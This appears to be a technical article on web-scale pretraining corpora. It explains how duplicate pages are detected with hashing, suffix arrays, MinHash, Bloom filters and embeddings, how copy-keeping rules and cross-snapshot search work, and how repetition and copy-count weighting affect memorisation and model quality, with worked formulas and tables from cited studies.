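The evidence so far concerns links, but data from He and Govindan allow a rough comparison that comes closer to real audiences. They applied the quality rules of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, to sites from Bing's results and to a random sample of Common Crawl sites. Among English pages of reasonable length, the rules kept 89% of those from the Bing sites and 85% of those from the Common Crawl sites. This small difference is consistent with a filter that mostly ignores popularity, though the two sets of pages are not strictly comparable, since the researchers loaded the Bing sites in a browser and took the others from raw HTML.

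Builders have little reason to add a popularity filter, and dropping obscure sites would probably reduce a model's knowledge. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports dividing a corpus into fifths by PageRank and finding that models trained on any one fifth did worse than a model trained on a random sample of the whole. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, had more success with betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path of links between two others. Text from peripheral hosts improved their models' scores on factual knowledge and common sense, while text from central hosts helped with symbolic reasoning. Training on an even mix of the two gave an average score of 41.4% over 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for random sampling.

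The crawl may further raise the share of unread pages in the corpus. The crawler covers most hosts almost completely, but Ostendorff estimates that one 2024 crawl missed about 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses it already had, many of them at news publishers and scholarly repositories. News sites tend to have large audiences, so people probably read many of the missing pages.

### What a direct measurement would need

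A direct measurement would take a random sample of addresses from a finished corpus and look up how many people opened each page. The sample need not be large. To estimate the unread share to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400 pages.

Getting the visitor counts is much harder. They are in the site owners' server logs, and nearly every page in the sample has a different owner. Owners who agree to share their counts may also run busier sites than those who refuse or never answer. A content delivery network such as Cloudflare, which handles requests for many sites, could check a list of corpus addresses against its logs and publish only the totals. Its customers are not a random sample of the web either, but the result would still be far better than an estimate from links.

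The logs would include visits from crawlers, so a page that no person has read can have hundreds of requests. They could also miss people who read older pages. If all twelve people read the forum post in its first week, a log that goes back only three months would include none of them. The results should give the share of pages and the share of tokens below several thresholds, such as 1, 10 and 100 readers a year.

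People may read a text at one address and not at another, so the count should cover every address in the duplicate cluster, including those that deduplication removed. A second sample, drawn from the pages that the filters removed, would show whether filtering raises or lowers the unread share, which studies of links cannot determine.

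## How are copies found, and which ones are missed?

Duplicate clusters, and the duplication rates measured from them, include only the copies that a program recognised. The most thorough search would compare every page with every other. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this for 3 million Common Crawl documents in five days. The October 2026 snapshot has 720 times as many pages and so about 520,000 times as many pairs, which would take the same machine about 7,000 years to compare. All practical methods skip most of these comparisons, and each shortcut misses different copies.

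### Identical text

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same number and different texts almost never do, so a builder can compute one hash per document and look for repeats. Li and colleagues did this with the SHA-256 function, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the same step with an older function, MD5. Hashing takes little computation, but changing one character gives a different number, so it can miss a copy that differs only by a menu left over from the web page.

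Builders can make hashing catch more near-identical copies by simplifying the text and hashing smaller pieces. The pipeline in *CCNet* (2019) hashes each paragraph separately after converting it to lower case, replacing numbers with 0, and removing punctuation and accents. It catches a copied paragraph even if the rest of the page is different, and it also removes menus and cookie warnings, which recur on many pages. But if a scraper changes one word in every paragraph, none of the paragraphs match the originals.

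A suffix array can be used to find repeated passages wherever they start and end. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents in a corpus into one long sequence and sorted its suffixes, the stretches of text that run from some position to the end. In their example, the sorted suffixes of "banana" are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The two suffixes that begin with the repeated string "ana" are next to each other, so a program can find every repeated passage by comparing neighbours. Lee's team looked for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, and deleted each from one of the two documents.

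This method finds an excerpt inside a long page, which most others miss. It misses copies with small but frequent changes, because no matching run reaches 50 tokens. The array takes 8 bytes per token, or 120 terabytes for FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens after its final filters. *Olmo 3* split its corpus into 56 parts for this search, so the search could miss passages whose copies fell in different parts.

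### MinHash

MinHash is the standard way to find near-duplicates. It compares documents by their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Descale the machine every three months" has two 5-grams, "descale the machine every three" and "the machine every three months", and a 1,000-word article has 996. If A and B are the sets of 5-grams in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

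or shared 5-grams divided by all distinct ones.

To estimate s without comparing the sets directly, a program applies a hash function to every 5-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Each distinct 5-gram across the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents have the same minimum if and only if the 5-gram with the smallest hash occurs in both, so the chance that their minimums agree equals s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short list of numbers, called its signature.

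Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so the program uses locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar documents into the same group. It divides each signature into b bands of r hashes and compares only documents that agree on a whole band. The chance that two documents agree on all r hashes in one band is sʳ, so the chance that they differ somewhere in it is 1 − sʳ. The chance that they differ in all b bands is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, and the chance of at least one matching band is

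1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. This setting matches 77% of page pairs with similarity s = 0.75, but only 5% of those with s = 0.5.

Suppose a mirror copies a 1,000-word article and adds 300 words of menus. The original has 996 5-grams, all of which also occur in the copy, and the copy has 1,296. The similarity is 996/1,296, or about 0.77, and the chance of a match is

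1 − (1 − 0.77⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 84%.

If the mirror adds 1,000 words instead, s falls to about 0.5 and the copy escapes 95% of the time.

The chance of a match therefore depends heavily on text extraction. If extraction removes all but 50 of the 300 added words, s rises to 0.95 and a match is almost certain. But if the copy keeps all 300 and the original page also keeps 300 words of different menu text, s falls to 0.62 and the chance of a match falls to 28%.

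The forum post's altered copy is a borderline case. Suppose the post has 200 words, and the third scraper cuts the last 30 and inserts a 30-word advertisement in the middle. The two versions share 162 of 230 5-grams, so s is 0.70 and the chance of a match is 58%. If the builder uses the same hash functions for all ten snapshots, the two texts will match in every snapshot or in none.

More hash functions make the cut-off sharper. The developers of GPT-3 used only 10, according to the engineering blog Made of Bugs. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes using 9,000 and reports that lighter settings, such as The Pile's 10, removed fewer duplicates and produced worse models. Lee's team also used 9,000. Penedo's team chose 112 because the extra hashes cost a lot of computation and mostly affect pairs near the threshold. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, aimed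 for a threshold of 0.7 with 14 bands of 9, and Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used 8 bands of 8 for a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The formula gives these chances of a match:

| Setting | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.77 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues, 14 bands of 8 | 5% | 56% | 84% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Hojel and colleagues, 14 bands of 9 | 3% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 99.9% |
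| Kocur, 8 bands of 8 | 3% | 38% | 65% | 77% | 99% |
| Lee and colleagues, 450 bands of 20 | 0.04% | 30% | 91% | 99.5% | 100% |

So a stated threshold of 0.7 can mean that more than half of the pairs at exactly 0.7 go unmatched.

Many pipelines check each pair found through the bands. The Olmo team computed the exact Jaccard similarity, while Lee's team and Reflection used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes using 14 bands of 8 on runs of five characters instead of five words, then requiring an estimated similarity of at least 0.8. Such checks remove false matches, but they can't recover pairs that the bands missed, and they can also let copies through. At Olmo's cut-off of 0.80, the mirror with 300 words of menus always stays in the corpus because its similarity is only 0.77.

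Penedo's team skipped this check and treated any matching band as proof of duplication, which can delete original text. Suppose a village council publishes two sets of minutes, each with 150 words of its own and the same 850 words of standard notices. Their similarity is 0.74, so the program has a 73% chance of treating them as copies and discarding one.

Clustering adds to the risk. In FineWeb, if pages A and B both match page C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B have little in common. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system built at Zyphra that avoids such chains because common boilerplate would link huge numbers of pages. The system handles each band separately.

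### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter saves memory by recording that a text has occurred without storing the text or its hash. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each document, k hash functions pick k positions in the row. If every bit there is already 1, the program drops the document as a copy. Otherwise it keeps the document and sets those bits to 1. RealNews used a Bloom filter to check articles' openings for copies.

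A Bloom filter never overlooks an exact repeat, but it sometimes mistakes a new text for an old one, because other documents happen to have set the same bits. After n documents in a row of m bits, the chance of this is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ.

A Bloom filter with 10 bits per document and seven hash functions has a 0.8% chance of wrongly reporting a new document as already seen. If the corpus grows to twice the planned size, the chance rises to 14%. Yang's team found that the error rate of LSHBloom, a system that stores MinHash bands in Bloom filters, grew once the corpus exceeded the planned capacity. PUFFER stores the bands themselves on disk and has no such limit.

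The settings used for a deduplication method can matter as much as the choice of method. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, tried four ways of removing duplicates and trained a one-billion-parameter model on each result. Average benchmark scores ranged only from 47.8% to 49.2%, and Bloom filters with different settings produced both the lowest and highest scores.

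### Comparing meaning

None of these methods detects the same content in different words. Semantic deduplication tries to, using an embedding model that turns each document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then looks for documents with similar lists, usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

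Texts about the same subject can be similar without being copies. Li's team had GPT-4o label pairs of documents, and it judged that 37.5% of pairs with similarity scores between 0.99 and 1.00 were not duplicates, rising to 85% for scores between 0.90 and 0.92. Technical documents are especially likely to be mistaken for copies because they share so much specialist vocabulary.

Li's team therefore requires more than one match. Each match adds at most 8 points, depending on how close it is, and the program removes a document only when its total exceeds 10. This reduced false matches in the top band from 37.5% to 28%. A document with only one close match is never removed at this step, so if a scraper rewrites an obscure page once, both versions stay.

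### Searching one snapshot or all of them

Builders also have to decide which documents to search together for copies. If they search each snapshot separately, they never compare an original that appears only in March with a mirror that appears only in June. Members of a Hugging Face forum found the resulting copies in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. It has about 1.28 billion documents but only 324 million distinct texts.

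Searching all the snapshots together removes far more copies, but Penedo's team found that it could lower the quality of what remained. They worked backwards from the newest snapshot, so an old snapshot kept only text that didn't match anything in a later one. In a snapshot from late 2013, this removed about 460 billion tokens and left 31 billion. The team deleted the copies within the removed text, then trained one model on it and another on the remaining text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The remaining text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

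The likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, which leaves the old snapshot with mostly pages that disappeared. A different rule for choosing which copy to keep would spread the good pages more evenly across snapshots. Penedo's team instead suspects that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

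Other builders do search across snapshots. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, describes a single search for each language. The RefinedWeb team was limited by computing power, so it divided Common Crawl into 100 parts and searched each one separately.

### Which copy stays

None of the usual rules for choosing the copy to keep checks who published first:

| Rule | Source | When the mirror wins |
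|---|---|---|
| Keep a random copy | Penedo and colleagues | Often, if mirrors outnumber the original |
| Keep the newest crawl | *Olmo 3* | The original has gone offline, or the crawler visited the mirror later |
| Keep the longest | Kocur | The mirror adds menus or advertisements |
| Keep the first one processed | Yang and colleagues | The mirror was in an earlier batch of data |
| Keep the higher-ranked source or better text | *Beam Model Technical Report* | The mirror comes from a preferred source or scores higher for quality |

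*WanJuan-CC* (2024) also describes giving priority to the newest crawl.

If the builder chooses at random among the forum post and its three copies, the original has a 1 in 4 chance of being kept. If the builder searches each of the ten snapshots separately, about two or three of the ten surviving records will have the forum's address, and there is a 6% chance that none will. Keeping an identical copy instead of the original makes the recorded source wrong but doesn't change the text the model is trained on. Keeping a near-duplicate can change the text too. If the builder keeps the third scraper's version, the corpus loses the last paragraph of the post and gains an advertisement.

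Removing duplicates can also lose the post entirely. FineWeb2 removed duplicates before filtering for quality. In that order, a program can keep the version with the advertisement, discard the three clean ones, and then reject the version it kept for low quality.

Reflection's rule for code comes closest to using evidence of an audience. When identical files occur in several repositories, it keeps the one from the repository with the most stars and forks, which suggest that other programmers have liked or used the project. Web pages have no equally simple measure, but a dataset builder could at least compare the copies' crawl dates and addresses before choosing which to keep. The software that comes with *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, makes this possible because it can keep every copy and label it with its cluster instead of deleting all but one.

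A wrong choice about which copy to keep is hard to undo in a corpus that keeps growing. PUFFER checks each new batch of data against a permanent index, and Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion documents. If the first batch contains a mirror and the second contains the original, PUFFER discards the original as a copy. If the mirror's owner later demands its removal, Zyphra can delete the first batch from the index within minutes, but Yang's team notes that recovering documents like the discarded original means processing the later batches again.

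### What escapes

The formula also gives the chance of catching other kinds of copy. The table below assumes a 1,000-word article, FineWeb's MinHash setting and a search for repeated passages of 50 tokens:

| Copy | s | Chance of a MinHash match | Does a passage search find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article plus 300 words of menus | 0.77 | 84% | Yes |
| The whole article, one word in 20 replaced | 0.60 | 21% | No |
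| A 500-word excerpt | 0.50 | 5% | Yes |
| The whole article inside a 5,000-word page | 0.20 | Under 0.01% | Yes |
| A full paraphrase | Near 0 | Almost none | No |
| A translation | Near 0 | Almost none | No |

Replacing one word in 20 hides a copy so well because each new word changes five 5-grams. The two texts are still 95% the same by edit distance, so Lee's check would easily count them as duplicates, but in most cases no band matches and the pair is never checked. A scraper could make such changes automatically with a list of synonyms. Embeddings might catch these copies and full paraphrases, and a multilingual embedding model might catch translations, but they would also bring the false matches that Li's team found.

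Jaccard similarity also misses excerpts and the long pages that contain them, because the score for two texts can't exceed the length of the shorter divided by the length of the longer, even when the copying is exact. Containment, the share of one document's n-grams that occur in the other, is a better measure for these cases. It equals 1 for an article quoted in full inside a long page.

After removing near-duplicates from the Polish corpus, Kocur tested a sample of 2,944 documents and found that 180 of them, about 6%, were still at least half contained in the rest of the corpus. Reflection also uses containment, but only to keep test questions out of the training data. It deletes any training document that contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-grams.

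Copy detection can miss a later crawl of a page that has grown, such as a forum thread that doubled in length between two snapshots, just as it can miss an excerpt.

### How many copies do real searches miss?

The bands also miss some pairs that meet the definition of a near-duplicate. Bore's team used its five-day comparison as an answer key for documents with a similarity of at least 0.7. IBM's version of MinHash took two hours and found 92% of the duplicates. Duplicates made up 40% of the collection, or 1.2 million documents, so it missed roughly 96,000 of them. Other systems found between 51% and 82%. Bore's own system is up to eight times as fast as IBM's, but in larger collections it found only 94% to 97% of the duplicates that IBM's found. These figures measure only failures of the search, so they don't count missed paraphrases, which aren't in the answer key either.

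Among the pages left after MinHash, Li's team found two main kinds of repetition: repeated crawls of the same page with small changes, and template pages such as tax calculators. In some clusters of template pages, up to 99.96% of the documents were redundant. Among mathematics and physics pages, the embedding step found another 682,400 duplicates, bringing the total to 1.65 million. MinHash had therefore found about 59% of them, the same share as among pages from calculators and similar practical sites. The true shares are probably higher, because some of the embedding matches will be wrong.

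The best test against known copies uses old newspapers. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) had research assistants go through American newspaper front pages from four days between 1930 and 1974 and group every article that came from the same original, usually a news agency's report. Local editors had often shortened these reports, and scanning had introduced errors. On average, two versions of the same article had a 5-gram similarity of only 0.23, and 19% of pairs had no run of ten words in common. With FineWeb's setting, a pair at 0.23 has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of a match.

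Silcock's team tuned each method to this material and scored how well its clusters agreed with the human ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. MinHash scored 73.7, and an embedding model trained on similar articles scored 91.5. MinHash should do better on web pages, which have few scanning errors, but it may still miss copies of news stories that editors and aggregators have shortened or rewritten.

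The team then ran both methods on about 13 million web articles from C4's news portion. The embedding model placed 902,019 articles in clusters and MinHash placed 81,994. Most of the additional matches appear to be real. In a sample of 50 clusters that only the embedding model had found, 20% were wrong, often because one article was an update of the other.

That elevenfold gap makes MinHash look weaker than it is, because Silcock's team used strict settings, with runs of ten words and a threshold of 0.8. Lee's team used 5-grams and 9,000 hashes, and found near-duplicates for 13.63% of the articles in the larger RealNews collection. The embedding model found them for about 7% of the articles in Silcock's collection. The two collections were cleaned differently, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a thorough MinHash search clearly finds far more reprinted news than Silcock's MinHash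 search did.

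## Does training on many copies help or harm a model?

Training on the same text many times usually harms a model. It wastes training on text the model has already learned and makes the model more likely to recite that text. But pages that appear several times in a crawl tend to be better than pages that appear once, so a builder who removes duplicates without counting them loses useful information. The best results so far come from training on one or a few copies of each document and using the original number of copies, together with a quality score, to decide which documents to favour.

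### What repetition costs

The simplest harm is wasted computation. One pass over FineWeb's 36 trillion filtered tokens would use about 89% of its computation on text that also appears elsewhere in the corpus. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates from cleaner datasets and still made them up to 19% smaller. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on C4 with and without its duplicates. The models trained without the duplicates predicted new text at least as well. In some cases their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was up to 10% lower.

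Removing duplicates also reduced copying. Lee's team had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt, and counted a token as memorised if it was part of a run of 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data. After one pass over the original C4, 1.9% of the model's output was memorised. The figure was 0.19% for the model trained on C4 without near-duplicates and 0.14% for the one trained on C4 without repeated passages. When given the first 32 tokens of a duplicated document, the model trained on the original C4 produced a nearly exact copy of what came next more than 40% of the time.

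The models trained on deduplicated text still completed documents that originally had copies more often than documents that never did. Lee's team suspects that the deduplication wasn't strict enough. Another possible reason is that much duplicated text comes from templates, which are easy to guess.

Most of the recited text looked harmless, but private details can leak in the same way. Copies can also make a model look better than it is. About 14% of the RealNews articles set aside for testing had a near-duplicate in the training data. On a different dataset, an existing model, Transformer-XL, had a perplexity (lower is better) of 10 on test passages with a near-duplicate in training and 24 on the rest.

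Duplicates may do less damage in corpora with less web text. *What's In My Big Data?* mentions that Biderman and colleagues (2023) found evidence that deduplicating such a corpus does not bring the usual benefits.

### How memorisation grows with the number of copies

In an ordinary corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, solved this by choosing the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into a cleaned web corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the tokens. Wei and colleagues report that Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found repeated data could seriously degrade a model when it exceeded 3%, a far larger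 share.

Memorisation rose with the number of copies, but the number needed to detect it depended on the test. With Wikipedia passages, the larger model trained on the smaller corpus assigned the text a measurably higher probability after 4 copies, but a test of word-for-word recitation detected no memorisation until 16 copies. With biographies, 16 copies were enough for the same model to fill in a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy, provided the prompt supplied most of the other details.

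The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and Wei's team concludes that the effect depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is one copy per 6.25 billion. Matching that rate in a corpus the size of FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, would take 2,400 copies. All forty records of the forum post about descaling an espresso machine would amount to only a quarter of a copy per 100 billion tokens, so a model trained once on such a corpus would probably not learn to recite the post. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which covered only a fivefold range of corpus sizes. It also doesn't account for model size, and the larger Hubble models memorised text after fewer copies than the smaller ones. Boilerplate differs from the forum post because it is copied far more often, with 61,036 copies of the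 sentence about wedding designs in C4 alone.

Memorisation also depends on when the copies occur in training. Wei's team trained six further models with the insertions confined to one part of training. A model trained on all the copies in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while one trained on them in the last quarter memorised more than one trained on them throughout. Having more copies makes a text much more likely to appear late in training. In a randomly ordered corpus, a text with one record has a 75% chance of not appearing in the last quarter. With ten records, that chance falls to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

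### Copies that someone has altered

Scraper sites often change what they copy. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation. They generated passages of 100 tokens, made altered versions of each, and further trained four small pretrained models on both. They then tested how reliably they could tell from the probabilities a model assigned to a passage whether the passage had been in its training data. They repeated the experiment with exact copies so that they could express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact copies, each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

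| Change made to each copy | Worth, where an exact copy is 1 |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.60–0.65 |
| Passage shuffled until 10% of token pairs are in the wrong order | About 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
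| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Shared wording explains most of these differences. Replacing a tenth of the tokens with random ones, which often ruins the meaning, still gave 0.54. GPT-4o's paraphrases counted for more than Llama's and also kept more of the original's word sequences.

Many altered copies that escape deduplication therefore still add to memorisation. Suppose a scraper replaces every tenth word of an article with a synonym. The copy shares only a third of its 5-grams with the original by Jaccard similarity, and FineWeb's MinHash setting has about a 0.2% chance of matching the two. Yet each such copy is worth roughly 0.6 of an exact one. If ten scrapers do this, the original and its copies together have the effect of about

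1 + 10 × 0.6 = 7

exact copies, and deduplication would probably remove none of them.

Cutting or inserting whole paragraphs affects some passages more than others. In the third scraper's version of the forum post, any passage entirely before or after the advertisement is still an exact copy and counts in full. A passage that the advertisement interrupts counts somewhat less, and this version contributes nothing for the paragraph it omits.

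Real corpora contain many altered copies. An earlier version of the work, *Mosaic Memory* by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), reports that almost 30% of the repeated 100-token sequences it examined in The Pile also had a version with no more than four tokens replaced. For the later paper, the researchers searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and found that each also had an average of 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits. If each altered version has 0.6 to 1.0 times the effect of an exact copy, the total effect rises from that of 1,000 exact copies to that of 3,400 to 5,000. The usual method of deleting repeated 50-token passages would leave many of the altered versions in place.

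However, sequences with 1,000 copies are often templates. One of the paper's examples is a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. An ordinary scraped article would have far fewer versions. The researchers also caution that they used small models and added the passages after the main pretraining, and that larger models trained from scratch might retain meaning better.

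### Learning rare facts

A model that can recite a page may still fail to answer a question about it. In the Hubble experiments, the biography test was easy when the prompt included most of the biography and much harder when it gave only the person's name, which is often all a real user would type. Models also learned some kinds of detail better than others from the same text. Results for occupations and email addresses, for example, differed from the rest.

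Training on the same facts in varied wording helps a model recall them. Wei's team also trained models on biographies paraphrased by GPT-4.1 mini. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter version was better at recalling details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. This is consistent with Shilov's finding that paraphrases add little to memorisation, because Shilov's team tested memory for particular wording and Wei's tested memory for facts. Ten exact copies of a web page mostly teach a model to continue that page, while ten sites that paraphrase it make the facts easier to recall from a short question. But when Wei's team paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model still couldn't answer the originals.

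Including a test question and its answer just once in 100 billion training tokens raised the Hubble models' accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on two tests of common sense. The gain was largely confined to the questions in the training data. A fact on a single page that was crawled once is far rarer in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and a model may well not retain it.

How well a model memorises a text seems to depend much less on how many people read it than on how many copies are in the training data. Wei's team inserted passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books, classified by downloads, expecting models to memorise the popular ones better because other pages discuss them. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference and the larger ones only a slight one. A model can therefore memorise an obscure page with many copies about as well as a famous one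 with the same number.

### Why removing every copy can make a model worse

When Penedo and colleagues tested the 2013 snapshot, the text that global deduplication had removed produced a better model than the text it had kept. The team had first removed the duplicates within that text, which left 171 billion tokens, so the advantage came from better documents rather than from repeated copies.

Penedo's team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens sampled from each version of FineWeb. Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots raised scores only slightly compared with no deduplication. Removing them within each snapshot separately gave much better scores, matching those of models trained on RefinedWeb.

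Sampling helps to explain why. The 350 billion tokens are 1.75% of the 20 trillion that remain after deduplication within snapshots. A page whose text survives in 90 snapshots has 90 records, so its chance of appearing in the sample at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0175)⁹⁰ ≈ 80%.

A page captured once has a 1.75% chance of being in the sample. After global deduplication, both pages have one record among 4 trillion tokens and the same chance of about 9%. Deduplicating within snapshots therefore favours pages that stay online for years, but in a sample this small each of them rarely appears more than a few times. A run on all 20 trillion tokens would include the long-lived page 90 times, which could change the balance between better text and wasted repetition.

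This advantage probably comes far more from pages that stay online across many snapshots than from pages that other sites copy. Deduplication within a snapshot keeps only one copy of a page and its mirror, so the mirror adds weight only in snapshots that missed the original. Penedo's team also tried keeping one document per address across all the snapshots, which removes the extra weight of long-lived pages but keeps many copies at other addresses. This produced worse models, as did three methods that removed repeated lines across snapshots.

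Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, separated the effect of training on copies from that of selecting documents that have been copied. They selected 138 billion tokens in several ways from DCLM-baseline and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. DCLM-baseline is a heavily filtered web corpus from the DataComp-LM project that still contains many duplicates because its builders searched for them in each part of the corpus separately. The scores below are an average over 22 tasks and the result on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

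| How the team chose the text | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole duplicate clusters, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Keep one copy of everything, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from the corpus as it stands | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Keep one copy of documents that rank high for both copy count and quality score | 46.1 | 46.0 |

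The first selection reproduced the corpus's natural pattern of repetition, and the model trained on it did worst, scoring no better than guessing on MMLU. Documents with at least seven copies made good training text after the team removed the extra copies, although the seven-copy minimum excluded over 96% of the documents in the corpus. Random sampling also worked well, since a document with many copies is more likely to be drawn but is seldom drawn repeatedly.

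The harm from global deduplication may shrink as models improve. Fang's team found a gap of only 1.7 points on the 22 tasks and 1.5 on MMLU when it used models of about 12 billion parameters and another team's deduplicated version of the corpus. The 7-billion-parameter models were near the point where models start to beat chance on MMLU, so a modest difference in the data could change their scores a lot.

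Deduplication can also remove information about where a text came from. Lee's team points out that credits are often repeated across documents. If a news agency's standard credit line appears under thousands of articles, a program that deletes repeated passages could remove the credit but keep the articles, so the model would learn the content without its attribution.

### Weighting documents by their copies

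Some dataset builders remove duplicates, record the size of each duplicate cluster, and then repeat some documents a chosen number of times. *K2-V2* describes this control over repetition as the main benefit of finding near-duplicates. Tang and colleagues say that the plain deduplicated version of TxT360 is not the best training mix, and their recipe expands about 5 trillion tokens to more than 15 trillion. *FineWeb2* reports using a document 3 times if its cluster has 2 to 5 copies, 5 times for 6 to 100 copies, 8 times for 101 to 1,000, and 10 times for more than 1,000.

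This table shows how often a model would read three texts in one pass over the corpus, assuming that every copy is detected:

| Policy | Council minutes, captured once | Forum post, 40 records in 10 snapshots | Advertisement, 1 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every record | 1 | 40 | 1 million |
| Keep one per snapshot | 1 | 10 | Up to 96 |
| Keep one overall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TxT360's weights | 1 | 5 | 10 |

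TxT360's weights greatly reduce the advertisement's influence, but the advertisement still counts twice as much as the forum post. The example is realistic because Zyphra found a cluster of nearly a million documents in the DataComp-LM corpus that seemed to come from advertisements.

*FineWeb2* criticises the recipe for giving most weight to the most copied documents, which its builders found were generally of lower quality. They also point out that fixed cut-offs don't carry over between corpora, since a smaller corpus has smaller clusters. Their alternative, which they call rehydration, uses the quality filters to set the weights. For each cluster size c, they calculate r(c), the share of documents that the filters removed, and compare it with R, the share removed overall. A size with r(c) above R gets a weight of 1, and the size with the lowest removal rate, r_min, gets 10. The others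 fall in between. If the interpolation is linear, their weight is

w(c) = 1 + 9 × (R − r(c)) / (R − r_min).

For example, suppose the filters remove 50% of all documents, 30% of those in clusters of the best size, and 40% of those in clusters of another size. Documents in clusters of that other size then get a weight of 5.5.

In French, the filters removed an above-average share of documents that occurred only once and of those with the most copies. They removed the smallest share of documents with a moderate number of copies. The builders found a similar U-shaped curve in most of the languages they checked, although its position shifted with the size of the corpus. They also trained models on documents of different cluster sizes, and the results agreed closely with the removal rates. This suggests that the curve isn't just a product of the filters' criteria, which use only a document's text.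 In the builders' tests on nine languages, rehydration generally improved the models.

*Fine PT-PT Web* gives larger clusters more weight, but only up to a cap, because its builders regard very large clusters as a sign of spam or boilerplate. Cluster size can also depend on how often a site is crawled. The corpus comes from the Portuguese web archive, which crawls some news sites daily and the general web quarterly, so an unchanged news page can build up a large cluster much faster than an equally good page elsewhere.

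### When copying is a sign of quality

A moderate number of copies can mean that a page stayed online for years, that people reposted a good article, or that a scraper collected it. A very high number usually means a template or an advertisement. The count alone doesn't distinguish these causes, so a weighting scheme that uses only the count gives scraped pages extra weight. Under TxT360's weights, a page that the crawler captured once has a weight of 1. If one scraper copies it, the cluster has two documents and the weight triples, though no reader has shown any interest in the page. Each further copy adds less weight, and reaching the maximum of 10 takes more than 1,000 copies. Altered copies that escape detection avoid that limit because each enters the corpus as a separate document.

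Recording the number of snapshots as well as the number of copies would help, and TxT360 does this for many of its clusters. The sample record on its dataset card is, judging by its address, a blog post about LG televisions. It lists 166 copies from 57 snapshots, or about three per snapshot. Because a snapshot seldom holds the same address twice, much of that text was probably available at several addresses at once. The recipe would repeat it 8 times. A weight based on snapshots alone would ignore the extra copies within each snapshot, and the results from Penedo's team suggest that the number of snapshots is the better measure.

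A separate quality score is another safeguard. Fang's team ranked each document by copy count and by a classifier's score, and used the worse of the two ranks, so an advertisement with a million copies could not be selected on its count alone. Choosing documents by copy count without the classifier scored 41.7 on the 22 tasks and 28.5 on MMLU, well below the combined method. But the paper lists the same two scores for global deduplication, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

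### Does poor text crowd out knowledge?

Fang's team tested whether, for a fixed training budget, repeated training on good text produces a better model than a single pass over more text of lower quality. It compared ten epochs, or full passes, over DCLM-baseline with one pass over the larger corpus from which a classifier had selected DCLM-baseline as the best tenth. The ten epochs produced the better model at several training budgets. The advantage was larger on MMLU, which depends more on factual knowledge, than on the average of 22 tasks.

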